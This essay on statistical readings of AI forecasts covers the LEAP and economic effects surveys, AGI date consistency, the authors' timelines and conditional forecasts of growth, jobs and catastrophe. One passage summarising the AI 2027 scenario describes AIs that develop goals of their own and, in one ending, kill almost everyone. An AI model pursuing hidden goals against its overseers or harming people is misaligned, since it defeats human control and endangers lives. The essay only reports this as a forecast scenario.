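Statisticians separate the two cases by splitting the total variance into individual uncertainty and disagreement. For an event that either happens or doesn't, a forecast of probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Both panels average 20%, so each has a total variance of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. In the first panel, all of this comes from individual uncertainty. In the second, the variances of the members' forecasts average 0.0156, so individual uncertainty accounts for about 10% of the total and disagreement for the other 90%.

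Across the LEAP questions that let people express uncertainty about a quantity, Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the variation in forecasts came from individuals' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between forecasters. The balance depends on the question. For AI-assisted work hours, disagreement accounted for 35% of the variation in forecasts for 2025 and 47% in forecasts for 2030.

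On rapid progress, LEAP's experts look much more like people who are each unsure than like two confident camps. In 2025 their average answer was 23% and the middle half of answers ran from 10% to 30%, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 15 points. If the answers are probabilities, disagreement between experts makes up only about 13% of the total variance (0.0225 out of 0.177), or somewhat more if a few people answered very high.

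If a panel is split into two camps, one is badly wrong. Asking both what they expect to see in the next year is useful because events may soon show which one. If all the panelists are unsure, interviewing more experts is unlikely to help much.

### Why two groups of economists gave 10% and 20%

The gap between the two groups of economists is unlikely to be due to chance. With samples of 69 and 54 people and answers this spread out, the margin of error on the difference between the medians is about six points.

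Timing doesn't explain much of the gap either. The economic effects survey ran mostly between two LEAP waves, and the median for all experts was 20% in both. For timing to account for the gap, LEAP's experts would have had to become much more sceptical in the autumn and then change back by February. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the same panellists' expectations of AI's impact rose only modestly between summer 2025 and spring 2026.

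Wording is harder to rule out as an explanation. The first LEAP wave asked about shares of a future vote, which could have raised the figure for the rapid scenario. But the 2026 wave used a shortened version of the economic effects survey, so its wording was probably close to the original's. Some panellists may also have repeated the number they gave in 2025.

Another possibility is that economists had a stronger tendency to split probability equally among the three scenarios in LEAP's shorter survey, since their 20% for rapid progress is closer to a third than the longer survey's 10%. The slow scenario counts against this explanation. Its median was 40% among economists in the longer survey and 25% in LEAP, which is below a third and slightly further from it. Both groups gave moderate progress 50%. The difference seems to reflect greater optimism about AI's capabilities among LEAP's economists.

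That points to the panel's composition as an explanation, which Karger and colleagues also consider plausible. LEAP sought leading economists, especially those who study AI and new technology. Of the 69 economists in the economic effects survey, 24 came from the group that works on AI and 43 from the group that works on growth and technology more broadly. Economists who choose to study AI probably expect more from it than other economists do.

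Even so, specialisation probably explains only part of the gap. The AI experts in the economic effects survey had a median of 15%, so economists who thought like them would still have been five points below LEAP's. Superforecasters also gave a higher figure in LEAP (15%, compared with 10%), although both projects recruited them for the same kind of forecasting record. Taking part in LEAP may itself raise estimates. Its members forecast AI every month, can see what other panellists think, and spend far less time on each survey. But the public's medians were almost the same, at 20% and 19%, so any such effect doesn't apply to everyone.

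The institute could find out by randomly giving half of LEAP's economists the full eight-hour survey and the other half the short one. If both halves answered about 20%, the difference would come from who was surveyed rather than from the questionnaire. Until someone runs that test, "between 10% and 20%" is a fairer summary of what economists think than either median with a margin of error of three to five points.

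## Reading central forecasts and tail forecasts together

In early 2026, the median LEAP expert gave moderate AI progress a probability of about 50% and rapid progress 20%. The headlines "Experts expect moderate AI progress" and "Experts see a one in five chance of rapid AI progress" would both be accurate, because the first describes the middle of the forecast and the second describes how much probability lies at its fast end.

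A forecaster can think moderate progress is most likely and still consider rapid progress plausible. One who gives slow progress a 30% chance, moderate 50% and rapid 20% will name moderate as the best single guess, but that guess has a 50% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, there is a 40% chance that progress will be rapid.

The word "expect" is ambiguous too, because it can refer to the most likely outcome (the mode) or the middle one (the median). Superforecasters in the economic effects survey thought slow progress was the most likely scenario but gave it only 45% on average. Because that is less than half, the median outcome fell in the moderate scenario.

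### A mixture of three scenarios

An invented forecast shows what each summary number picks up. A forecaster wants to predict the longest software job that AI can do reliably at the end of 2030, measured in working days for a skilled person. In the slow scenario the answer is anywhere from 0 to 2 days, in the moderate one from 2 to 12, and in the rapid one from 12 to 112, with every length in a range equally likely. The overall forecast is a "mixture", in which each scenario counts in proportion to its probability. With weights of 30%, 50% and 20%, the main summary numbers are as follows:

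- The median is 6 days. The slow scenario covers the first 30% of the probability, so the median needs another 20 points from the moderate scenario's 50, which is two-fifths of the way from 2 to 12.
- The mean is 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.2 × 62, or 16.2 days.
- The 90th percentile is 62 days. Slow and moderate cover 80% of the probability, and the next 10 points reach halfway through the rapid range.

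The table varies the weight on rapid progress and splits the rest between the slow and moderate scenarios in the same ratio of three to five.

| Weight on rapid | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4 days | 8.6 | 11.2 | 7.6 |
| 10% | 4.9 days | 9.3 | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| 20% | 6.0 days | 11.0 | 62.0 | 16.2 |
| 30% | 7.4 days | 28.7 | 78.7 | 21.9 |

When the weight on rapid progress doubles from 10% to 20%, the median rises by about a day, the mean rises by more than half, and the 90th percentile becomes five times as large. Two forecasters can therefore publish nearly the same median even if one gives rapid progress twice as much weight as the other. The median also doesn't reflect how extreme a rapid outcome would be. If the rapid range ran to 212 days instead of 112, the median would still be 6, while the mean would rise to 26.2 and the 90th percentile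 to 112.

High percentiles can also miss rapid progress. If it has a 5% weight, even the 90th percentile falls inside the moderate range. Murphy and colleagues usually collected nothing above the 75th percentile, which in this example misses a rapid scenario with a one in five chance. Real scenarios overlap, so real percentiles would move more smoothly, but researchers interested in rapid progress should still ask for its probability directly.

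### Testing the 20% against the panel's AGI dates

A panel's answers to related questions should be consistent, and the eighth LEAP wave lets us check this. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 25% chance that this happens by 2039. Multiplying the two gives 20% by 2039. A few weeks earlier, the project's median expert had also given a 20% chance to rapid progress, in which AI surpasses the best people at most things, by the end of 2030. That sounds at least as demanding as AGI, so it is odd that it received the same probability for a date nine years earlier.

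The mismatch is larger than it looks, because the fair comparison is with the chance of AGI by the end of 2030. Spreading the 20% evenly from the survey date to the end of 2039 puts about 7% before 2031. But a median date of 2050 suggests that the yearly chance starts low and rises, and a smooth curve through the published dates puts only 2% or 3% before 2031. The gap to explain is therefore between 20% and a figure of 2% to 7%.

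| | AGI, eighth wave | Rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Beats a professional at the 90th percentile | Beats the best people |
| Breadth | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Most cognitive and physical work, including household robots |
| Cost | Up to five times the cost of human labour | No more than human labour |
| Availability | On sale | Some system can do it |
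| Rule | More than half the panel agrees that it exists | The closest of three descriptions |

The rapid scenario has the higher standard, the tighter cost limit and the robots, all of which should make it less likely than AGI. (A footnote in the institute's summary defines AGI differently, as outperforming the top human at the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That would bring the two standards closer together.)

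The best-match rule works in the other direction. AGI has to succeed in every desk occupation, so failure in one is enough to rule it out, while rapid progress only has to fit better than moderate progress. In the earlier example with five independent capabilities, the rule raised the chance of rapid progress from 3% to 19%. That increase is about the size of the gap here, so the rule could in principle explain the whole gap.

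But it would require unusual beliefs. If AGI has a 7% chance by 2030 and always counts as rapid progress, the other 13 percentage points must come from worlds where AI is close to beating the best people but still fails in some desk occupation. About two-thirds of the rapid worlds would then lack AGI. AI's abilities are uneven enough to make this reasonable, but it seems unlikely that most respondents worked it out.

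The majority requirement explains less. It could delay the AGI date, because experts may argue for years over whether a system counts as AGI. If they agree three years after the system arrives, the chance that AGI exists by the end of 2030 equals the chance of agreement by the end of 2033, which is about 11% if the probability is spread evenly. But a panel also decides whether progress was rapid, and experts who are slow to recognise AGI would probably be slow to call progress rapid too. The two decisions still differ in that AGI needs more than half the panel, whereas "rapid" can win with less.

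Multiplying medians adds some error because the product can differ from the median of the experts' individual products. For example, five experts might give AGI a 50%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% chance of ever arriving, and a 5%, 15%, 25%, 50% and 70% chance of arriving by 2039 if it ever does. The medians are 80% and 25%, and their product is 20%. Depending on how the experts' answers are paired, the median of the five individual products can range from 12.5% to 24%. An error of that size matters for the 2039 figure, but it is too small to raise 7% to 20%.

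The answer format may also contribute. With the weight assumed earlier, the pull towards equal shares would lead someone who believed 14% to answer 20%. Respondents to the AGI question gave a year, the format that produced earlier dates in the survey by Grace and colleagues. If it also did so here, the gap is larger than it looks.

Best match and the pull towards equal shares can plausibly explain most of the gap, but the forecasts are probably still somewhat inconsistent. Superforecasters gave a median AGI date of 2047, three years earlier than the experts' 2050, even though in early 2026 their median probability of rapid progress was lower than the experts', at 15%. This suggests that people answer the two questions differently, perhaps comparing stories when they judge rapid progress and extending trends when they date AGI. The institute could check this by comparing each person's eighth-wave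 dates for AGI and rapid progress. It would be a mistake to quote the 20% as the experts' chance of AGI by 2030, because their AGI dates imply a chance of less than 10%.

### What a single story is worth as a forecast

Some of the best-known forecasts about AI are stories rather than percentages. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story of the next few years, in which AI learns to automate coding in early 2027, speeds up AI research, and about a year later is far better than the best people at every cognitive task. China steals the leading American company's model. When the company finds signs that its AI has goals of its own, a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, they keep racing and the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, they slow down and the American AIs turn out to share human goals.

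In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, one of the writers, suggested that readers think of *AI 2027* as an "80th percentile fast scenario" rather than the team's median. This implies about an 80% chance that progress will be slower than in the scenario and a 20% chance that it will be at least as fast, whether or not the scenario's other events happen.

The chance of the exact story is far smaller than the 20% for speed. If progress is that fast, there might be a 50% chance that China steals the model, a 15% chance that the AIs develop the particular goals in the story, and a 60% chance that the committee votes to race. The chance of all four would then be 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.6, or 0.9%. Three further details with a 40% chance each would reduce it to about 0.06%. Most of these numbers are invented, but the 15% is in the range that Eli Lifland, another of the writers,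 recalled for the AIs' goals in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview.

Lifland said that making a claim more specific makes it less likely to be true but gives people something to argue with. The team tried to choose the most likely answer on the big questions, such as timing and government involvement, and then filled in details that it knew were each unlikely.

Choosing the most likely event at every step would have created a different problem. In Lifland's example, something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month. The best guess for any month is that nothing strange happens, so a story built from best guesses contains no surprises, even though the chance of three years without one is only 0.97³⁶, or about 33%. A story can therefore be the most likely single sequence of events and still be unlike most of the futures it is meant to represent. Lifland thought *AI 2027* probably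 included too few surprises.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, repeated an earlier objection that the future had only "some very small probability" of going exactly as described. That is correct, but it is also true of any equally detailed scenario, including one in which AI progress stalls. The objection is a good reason not to plan around the scenario's details, but it gives little reason to dismiss the pace of AI progress the scenario describes.

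The AI Futures Project trusts the earlier parts of its story more than the later ones. It runs a role-playing exercise that begins in the story's April 2027, and it explains in *About Us* that this is the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that, the outcome depends heavily on what governments choose to do, so the later events could be wrong even if AI advances on schedule.

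### The authors' dates, then and now

The title of AI 2027 also caused confusion. When the scenario came out in April 2025, 2027 was Daniel Kokotajlo's single most likely year for the surge in AI capabilities it describes, but his median was 2028. The median was later because the surge could come decades after the most likely year but only about two years before it. For example, a forecaster might give a 12% chance to the surge happening before 2027, 22% to 2027, 18% to 2028 and 48% to later years or never. In that forecast, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is a 78% chance that the surge doesn't happen then, and the median falls near the end of 2028.

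Several newspapers later compared the most likely year from the old forecast with the median from a newer one, which made the forecasters' change of mind look larger than it was. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives median dates for AGI, which readers can compare with each other. The team defines AGI as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

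| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The forecast dates then began to move earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The team uses that term for AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

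The forecasts changed much more in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. At that stage, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median for this had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

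The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz saw the same evidence but did not go as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it was only a possibility.

Marcus declared the scenario postponed in November 2025, when the authors' medians were getting later. A year on, their dates are about as early as they were at publication, or earlier. Shifts of two or three years in either direction are unsurprising in a forecast this wide, and a later median never ruled out 2027.

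Anyone who puts the probability of white-collar automation before 2028 at 35–65% should put the probability of rapid progress by 2030 at least roughly as high, because a shortfall in robotics alone would rarely stop the rapid scenario from being the best match. That is about two to three times the 20% that the LEAP experts gave. But the experts answered more than eight months before the November update and may have changed their minds since.

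### How well people state the tails

All these comparisons depend on people being able to put sensible numbers on unlikely events. Psychologists have found for decades that the ranges people give are too narrow. In many general-knowledge tests, ranges that people are 90% sure of contain the right answer only about half the time.

In the November update, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model-based forecast.

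One surprise is evidence that the tail was too thin, but not proof, because events with a 4% chance do happen. Someone who had thought 4% and 20% equally likely to be the right figure would now be 83% confident that it was 20% (0.20 divided by 0.24). The evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests, because METR's estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The 4% also came from a model rather than from the team's overall judgment. Zvi Mowshowitz thought that forecasters should have made many of these updates months earlier, given what the companies were already reporting. On that view, the thin tail came from forecasters' slow reactions as much as from bad luck.

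A forecast can miss because its range is too narrow or because its centre is in the wrong place, and the pattern of misses helps show which. A range that is too narrow produces surprises on both sides. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress over 18 months, superforecasters and the public most of all. In the fourth LEAP wave, the Forecasting Research Institute also found that benchmark results had outpaced most panellists' near-term forecasts. These misses were mostly in one direction, which looks more like a centre that was too low. Combining more forecasters would not fix this, because people who share an assumption tend to err in the same direction.

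Rounding makes the tails even less precise. The two surveys' early 2026 results for rapid progress included a median and two quartiles for each of ten groups, some of which overlapped. When rounded to whole percentages, 24 of those 30 numbers are multiples of five. If people used every whole number equally often, about six would be multiples of five.

An answer of 20% may therefore mean anything from about 17% to 23%, so the experts' median could stay the same even if their beliefs shifted by a few points. The relative error is larger for small probabilities. Someone who believes the chance is 2% but writes 5% has overstated it by a factor of two and a half, and changing the answer scale can shift very small probabilities by a much larger factor.

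Such errors can take many forecasts to show up in a track record. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 20 unrelated events that really have a 5% chance each. There is a 36% chance that none happens and the forecaster's record looks perfect. That chance falls below 5% only with 59 or more events. Questions about AI often depend on the same few models, so 59 of them provide much less evidence than 59 unrelated events.

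The panel will judge the rapid scenario only once. If progress by the end of 2030 isn't rapid, the result will favour an economist who said 10% over one who said 20% by 0.90 to 0.80, or 1.125 to 1. If it is rapid, the result will favour the economist who said 20% by two to one. Neither result would be enough to show who had the better estimate. A more informative test would take many shorter-term events to which the same people gave a 10% or 20% chance, and count how many happened.

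## Forecasting what would follow from rapid progress

A 14% or 20% chance of rapid progress matters most if a rapid world would be very different from a slow or moderate one. Researchers study the difference with conditional forecasts of growth, jobs, deaths and other outcomes. The size of the difference varies greatly by outcome. Economists expect annual US growth to be about one percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it, while LEAP's experts consider a global catastrophe caused by AI about five times as likely in a rapid world as in a slow one.

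### What economists expect in each scenario

Karger and colleagues asked each respondent to forecast the same quantity four times, once taking everything into account and once for each scenario. For the slow and moderate scenarios, they collected only a median. The economists' median forecasts for annual growth in US gross domestic product (GDP) were as follows:

| Period | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
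|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |

Growth averaged 2.4% in the five years before the survey, and about 4.1% during the post-war boom from 1951 to 1973. The forecasts for rapid progress are therefore roughly a milder version of that boom. The extra growth would make the economy 25% larger by 2050 than in the economists' overall forecast.

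Neither period is ideal for measuring the effect of rapid progress. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first period stops a year earlier, and most of 2025 was over before the survey began. If growth stayed at 2.4% from 2025 to 2027, it would have to reach about 4.7% in both 2028 and 2029 to bring the five-year average up to 3.3%. The second period starts 14 years after the scenario date. One economist said that growth would be highest while firms were adopting AI and fall afterwards. On that view, rapid progress by 2030 could cause a boom in the 2030s, between the two periods.

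The survey also covered work, wealth and income. The table gives median forecasts for 2050.

| | Latest figure | Overall, economists | Rapid, economists | Rapid, AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
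| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

Economists' forecasts for growth, work and wealth under rapid progress all have precedents. The richest tenth, for example, last held 80% of wealth in the late 1930s. Economists expect unemployment of only 6% in 2050 in this scenario, and AI experts expect 8%. The number of workers could still fall sharply, because people who stop looking for a job don't count as unemployed.

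AI experts and economists differ most on economic growth and how its gains are distributed. The AI experts' median forecast for growth under rapid progress is 3.7% for 2025–2029 and 5.3% for 2045–2049. They still expect a lower median household income than economists do, which makes sense if more of the extra output goes to the owners of AI and less to workers.

Both groups were very unsure about growth under rapid progress. For 2045–2049, the median economist's 10th and 90th percentiles were 1% and 7%, and the median AI expert's were 2.3% and 9.3%. Some economists thought that mass departures from the workforce or social unrest could reduce growth in that scenario.

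### Why the overall growth forecast barely moves

Economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined chance of 61%, yet their overall growth forecast is close to the recent trend. Multiplying each conditional forecast by the average probability of its scenario shows that these answers are consistent:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47%.

That is almost exactly the 2.5% that economists gave overall. The sum is only approximate because it mixes average probabilities with median growth rates.

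Now suppose economists raised the probability of rapid progress to 40%. If the other two probabilities shrank in proportion, to 27% and 33%, the overall growth forecast would rise to only 2.7%. Even a forecaster who was certain of rapid progress would expect growth of just 3.3%. The gap between the two panels of economists, whose medians were 10% and 20%, matters a good deal for judging AI but changes the growth forecast by about a tenth of a percentage point.

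If the chance of rapid progress stays at 14%, growth in the rapid scenario would have to reach about 21% a year to lift the overall growth forecast to 5%. Some people do expect growth that fast, and whether they are right matters more to the overall forecast than whether the chance of rapid progress is 10% or 20%.

The AI experts' answers are less consistent. The same sum gives 2.8% for 2025–2029 and 3.7% for 2045–2049, while their stated forecasts were 2.5% and 3.0%, respectively. Using medians may explain part of the gap, but some AI experts may also have kept their overall forecast close to the historical trend without fully accounting for what they expected from each scenario. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have relied too heavily on past data, which the survey displayed prominently.

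### Where the spread in the forecasts comes from

A fuller variance decomposition adds the scenarios to the earlier split between individual uncertainty and disagreement. Each simulated growth rate comes from picking an expert at random, then a scenario according to that expert's probabilities, and then a growth rate from that expert's forecast for the scenario. Repeating this many times gives a wide spread of growth rates, which has four sources: each expert's uncertainty about growth within a scenario, disagreement about growth within a scenario, each expert's uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and disagreement about which will happen.

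Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented forecasters and merge the slow and moderate scenarios into one because they had no percentiles for either scenario.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid | Growth if rapid | Growth if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% |

Each forecaster's growth estimate has a standard deviation of 0.9 points if progress is rapid and 0.6 if it is not. The average chance of rapid progress is 25%. Forecaster A accounts for four-fifths of that probability, so average growth in the rapid scenario is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6, or 7.6%. The same method gives average growth of 2.24% without rapid progress, which is 5.36 points lower.

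The variance between the scenarios is *p*(1 − *p*)*d*², where *p* is the average chance of rapid progress and *d* is the gap in growth between the scenarios. This gives 0.25 × 0.75 × 5.36², or 5.4, which is 89% of the total variance of 6.05. Finding out which scenario will happen would therefore remove most of the two forecasters' uncertainty about growth.

The real results look very different. The last column combines economists and AI experts.

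| Source of variance | Invented example | Experts' forecasts for 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 7.8% | 79.1% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 5.1% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 11% | 0.4% |

Within-scenario variance makes up 94.6% of the total variance in the experts' forecasts, and between-scenario variance makes up the other 5.4%. The between-scenario share is small because the average chance of rapid progress is only about 14% and growth differs by only about one point between scenarios. The variance between scenarios is therefore 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or about 0.12. The standard deviation of all the forecasts is 1.5 points, so the total variance is 2.25, and 0.12 is about 5% of that.

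Karger and colleagues compare the two kinds of disagreement, 15.5% and 0.4%, and conclude that experts differ mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy rather than about how fast AI will improve. But the 0.4% mostly reflects the earlier finding that the average expert expects only about one extra point of growth from rapid progress, so it doesn't show that experts agree about how fast AI will improve. If they disagreed as much as possible, with 14% certain of rapid progress and 86% certain that it won't happen, all of the 0.12 would be disagreement about the scenario. That would still be only about 5% of the total, a third of the measured disagreement about growth within scenarios.

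### Whether people disagree about AI or about economics

Karger and colleagues offer their result as a reply to the economist Tom Cunningham. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) compared 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Karger and colleagues quote his conclusion that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

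The two ends of Cunningham's list support this view. The economist Daron Acemoglu arrived at 0.07 points by assuming that AI can help with 20% of work tasks and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, so AI affects only 4.6% of all tasks. The estimate of 30 points comes from a model by the research group Epoch AI, in which there is enough computing power to automate most tasks within two decades. (Its lead author doesn't expect 30% growth in the US over the next ten years.) A model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh is more direct evidence, because only the speed of automation changes and the economic equations stay the same. Growth reaches about 18% a year, roughly ten times the usual rate, if AI can do everything within 20 years.

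Other entries on the list fit Cunningham's view less well. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula but read the evidence on each part of it differently, and their median estimate was 0.68 points, almost ten times his. The two estimates differ partly because of what AI can do, but also because of how much money it saves and how many firms will use it, which are economic questions.

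Cunningham and Karger's team could both be right, because they studied different groups. Cunningham compared models built on very different assumptions about the kind of AI. Karger and colleagues gave everyone the same description of the AI, and their panel included few people who expect explosive growth. Whether their result holds for the wider public debate depends on several choices in the analysis.

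Merging the slow and moderate scenarios has only a small effect on how the variance divides. It hides the economists' wide disagreement about slow progress, but their growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart. Separating the scenarios would raise the between-scenario share of the variance from about 5% to about 8%, and the share from disagreement about scenarios from 0.4% to perhaps 2%. Disagreement about growth within scenarios would still be much larger.

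The researchers also capped growth at 10% a year so that a few extreme forecasts would not dominate the variance. The cap makes a rapid world look less unusual, but removing it might not help Cunningham's case. If one expert in ten expected 30% growth under rapid progress and the rest expected 3.3%, then with the cap, disagreement within the rapid scenario would add 0.6 to the variance and the gap between scenarios would add 0.3. Without the cap, they would add 9.0 and 1.6, so the contribution from disagreement would grow more.

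The excluded answers are a bigger concern. The team dropped between 11% and 21% of the economists' forecasts, depending on the question, because they were inconsistent. For example, an economist who gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects median growth of 6% if it happens must give growth above 6% at least a 20% chance overall. If the 90th percentile of their overall forecast is 5.5%, they have given growth above 5.5% only a 10% chance, and the team drops their answers. People who expect a large effect from a fairly likely scenario are especially prone to this mistake, so excluding them probably makes the choice of scenario look less important than it is.

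The hardest problem is that the scenarios describe AI only up to the end of 2030. Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster who took part in the survey, explained why this matters in the blog post *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). The blogger expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s whether progress to 2030 was moderate or rapid, since the difference would shift the date by only a few years. The blogger gave rapid progress a 49% chance and forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050.

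This forecaster and a typical economist expect very different growth in the same scenario, so the decomposition would classify most of the gap between them as disagreement about economics, even though much of it is about what AI will be able to do after 2030. Two economists can both accept the rapid scenario and still imagine very different versions of 2050 if one assumes that progress stops in 2031 and the other assumes that it continues.

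The results for 2050 are consistent with this. Disagreement within scenarios accounts for 26% of the variance in the experts' growth forecasts for 2045–2049, up from 15.5% for 2025–2029. In their forecasts of the share of adults in the labour force, the figure rises from 14% for 2030 to 52% for 2050. Some increase is natural, because small differences of opinion about the economy grow over 20 years. The survey can't separate this effect from growing disagreement about AI.

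Bayesian Investor also doubts that capability and adoption can be forecast separately over such long periods. Economists usually assume that firms take decades to reorganise around a new technology. If AI can found and run companies, new firms could replace the old ones without waiting for them to reorganise, so a forecast of how fast AI spreads depends partly on assumptions about what it can do.

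Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have imagined different kinds of AI, but think the effect was limited. Respondents who departed from the scenario text mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This is a reasonable defence of the forecasts for 2030, but it gives little evidence of what respondents assumed about the following 20 years.

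For growth to 2030, the survey gives good evidence that its panel disagrees more about the economy than about AI. It does not show whether the same is true for 2050. A future survey could help answer this by also describing AI in 2040, or by asking respondents when they expect AI to be able to do nearly all work and comparing the growth forecasts of people who give similar dates.

### A small test with forecasters who disagree

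In a pilot study published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to speed up threefold, and what would happen to society if it did.

The study measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in methods. If a developer uses twice as much computing power and a new method halves the amount needed for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold. The study defined a threefold acceleration as effective compute growing at least as much, in some two-year period before 2029, as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median probability of such an acceleration was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

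Respondents then assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so most of the gap disappeared. Assuming a high score on a set of day-long research tasks changed little, because many respondents already expected AI to achieve that by 2027, and a hypothetical result is informative only if the forecaster is unsure that it will happen.

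The groups still disagreed widely about the consequences. The study asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption in one year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their probabilities by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. This didn't close the gap, because tripling 18%, for example, gives 54%, while tripling 0.4% gives 1.2%.

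The groups' written explanations show that they were again partly imagining different AI. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split about that. The result therefore supports Karger's team less clearly than it first appears to, because the groups' disagreement about AI's effects may partly reflect a disagreement about AI itself. With 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude, the exact medians deserve little weight, but the pattern is worth testing on a larger panel.

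### Catastrophe, crime and political freedom

LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, applied the scenarios to possible harms. The Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying by the end of it. These are the median expert's probabilities that AI will cause one:

| By | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
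|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The risk is five times as high in the rapid-progress scenario, both by 2050 and by 2100. For 2030 the ratio is more than twelve, but it depends on an answer below 0.1%, and people are poor at estimating probabilities that small.

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid, compared with about 30% if it is slow. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a disaster killed a tenth of the world's population.

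The probability of rapid progress matters much more for the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 than it does for growth. If rapid progress has a 20% probability, that scenario contributes two percentage points to the overall risk, and at 40% it contributes four. The overall risk rises by less than two points, because the other scenarios also carry some risk and become less likely, but the increase is still large relative to the overall risk.

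The institute also asked about political freedom. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are now classed as authoritarian, and the median expert expected that number to stay about the same until 2040. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that it would reach at least four. Respondents who expected high numbers thought AI would make surveillance and censorship more effective.

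The forecasts for smaller disasters are not conditional on a scenario. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Superforecasters are rarely more worried than experts, and they may be here because the threshold is so low compared with a global catastrophe.

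### Longer lives and more wealth

The same panel expected large benefits from rapid progress. In the tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about health, growth and happiness, and the median expert gave these forecasts:

| | Recent figure | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
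| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

Ten extra years of life would be close to the whole US gain since 1950. Many respondents doubted that new treatments would do much to reduce deaths from the three diseases in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep those deaths high. Several thought AI could help indirectly by reducing poverty.

In advanced economies, the median expert expected growth of 5% in 2050 after rapid progress, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. In developing economies, the forecast was close to 6%, about the same as in the 2000s. Some respondents thought that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, so poorer countries could no longer use it to move workers into more productive jobs, as they have in the past. The median expert gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10% in advanced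 economies, well outside the economists' usual range.

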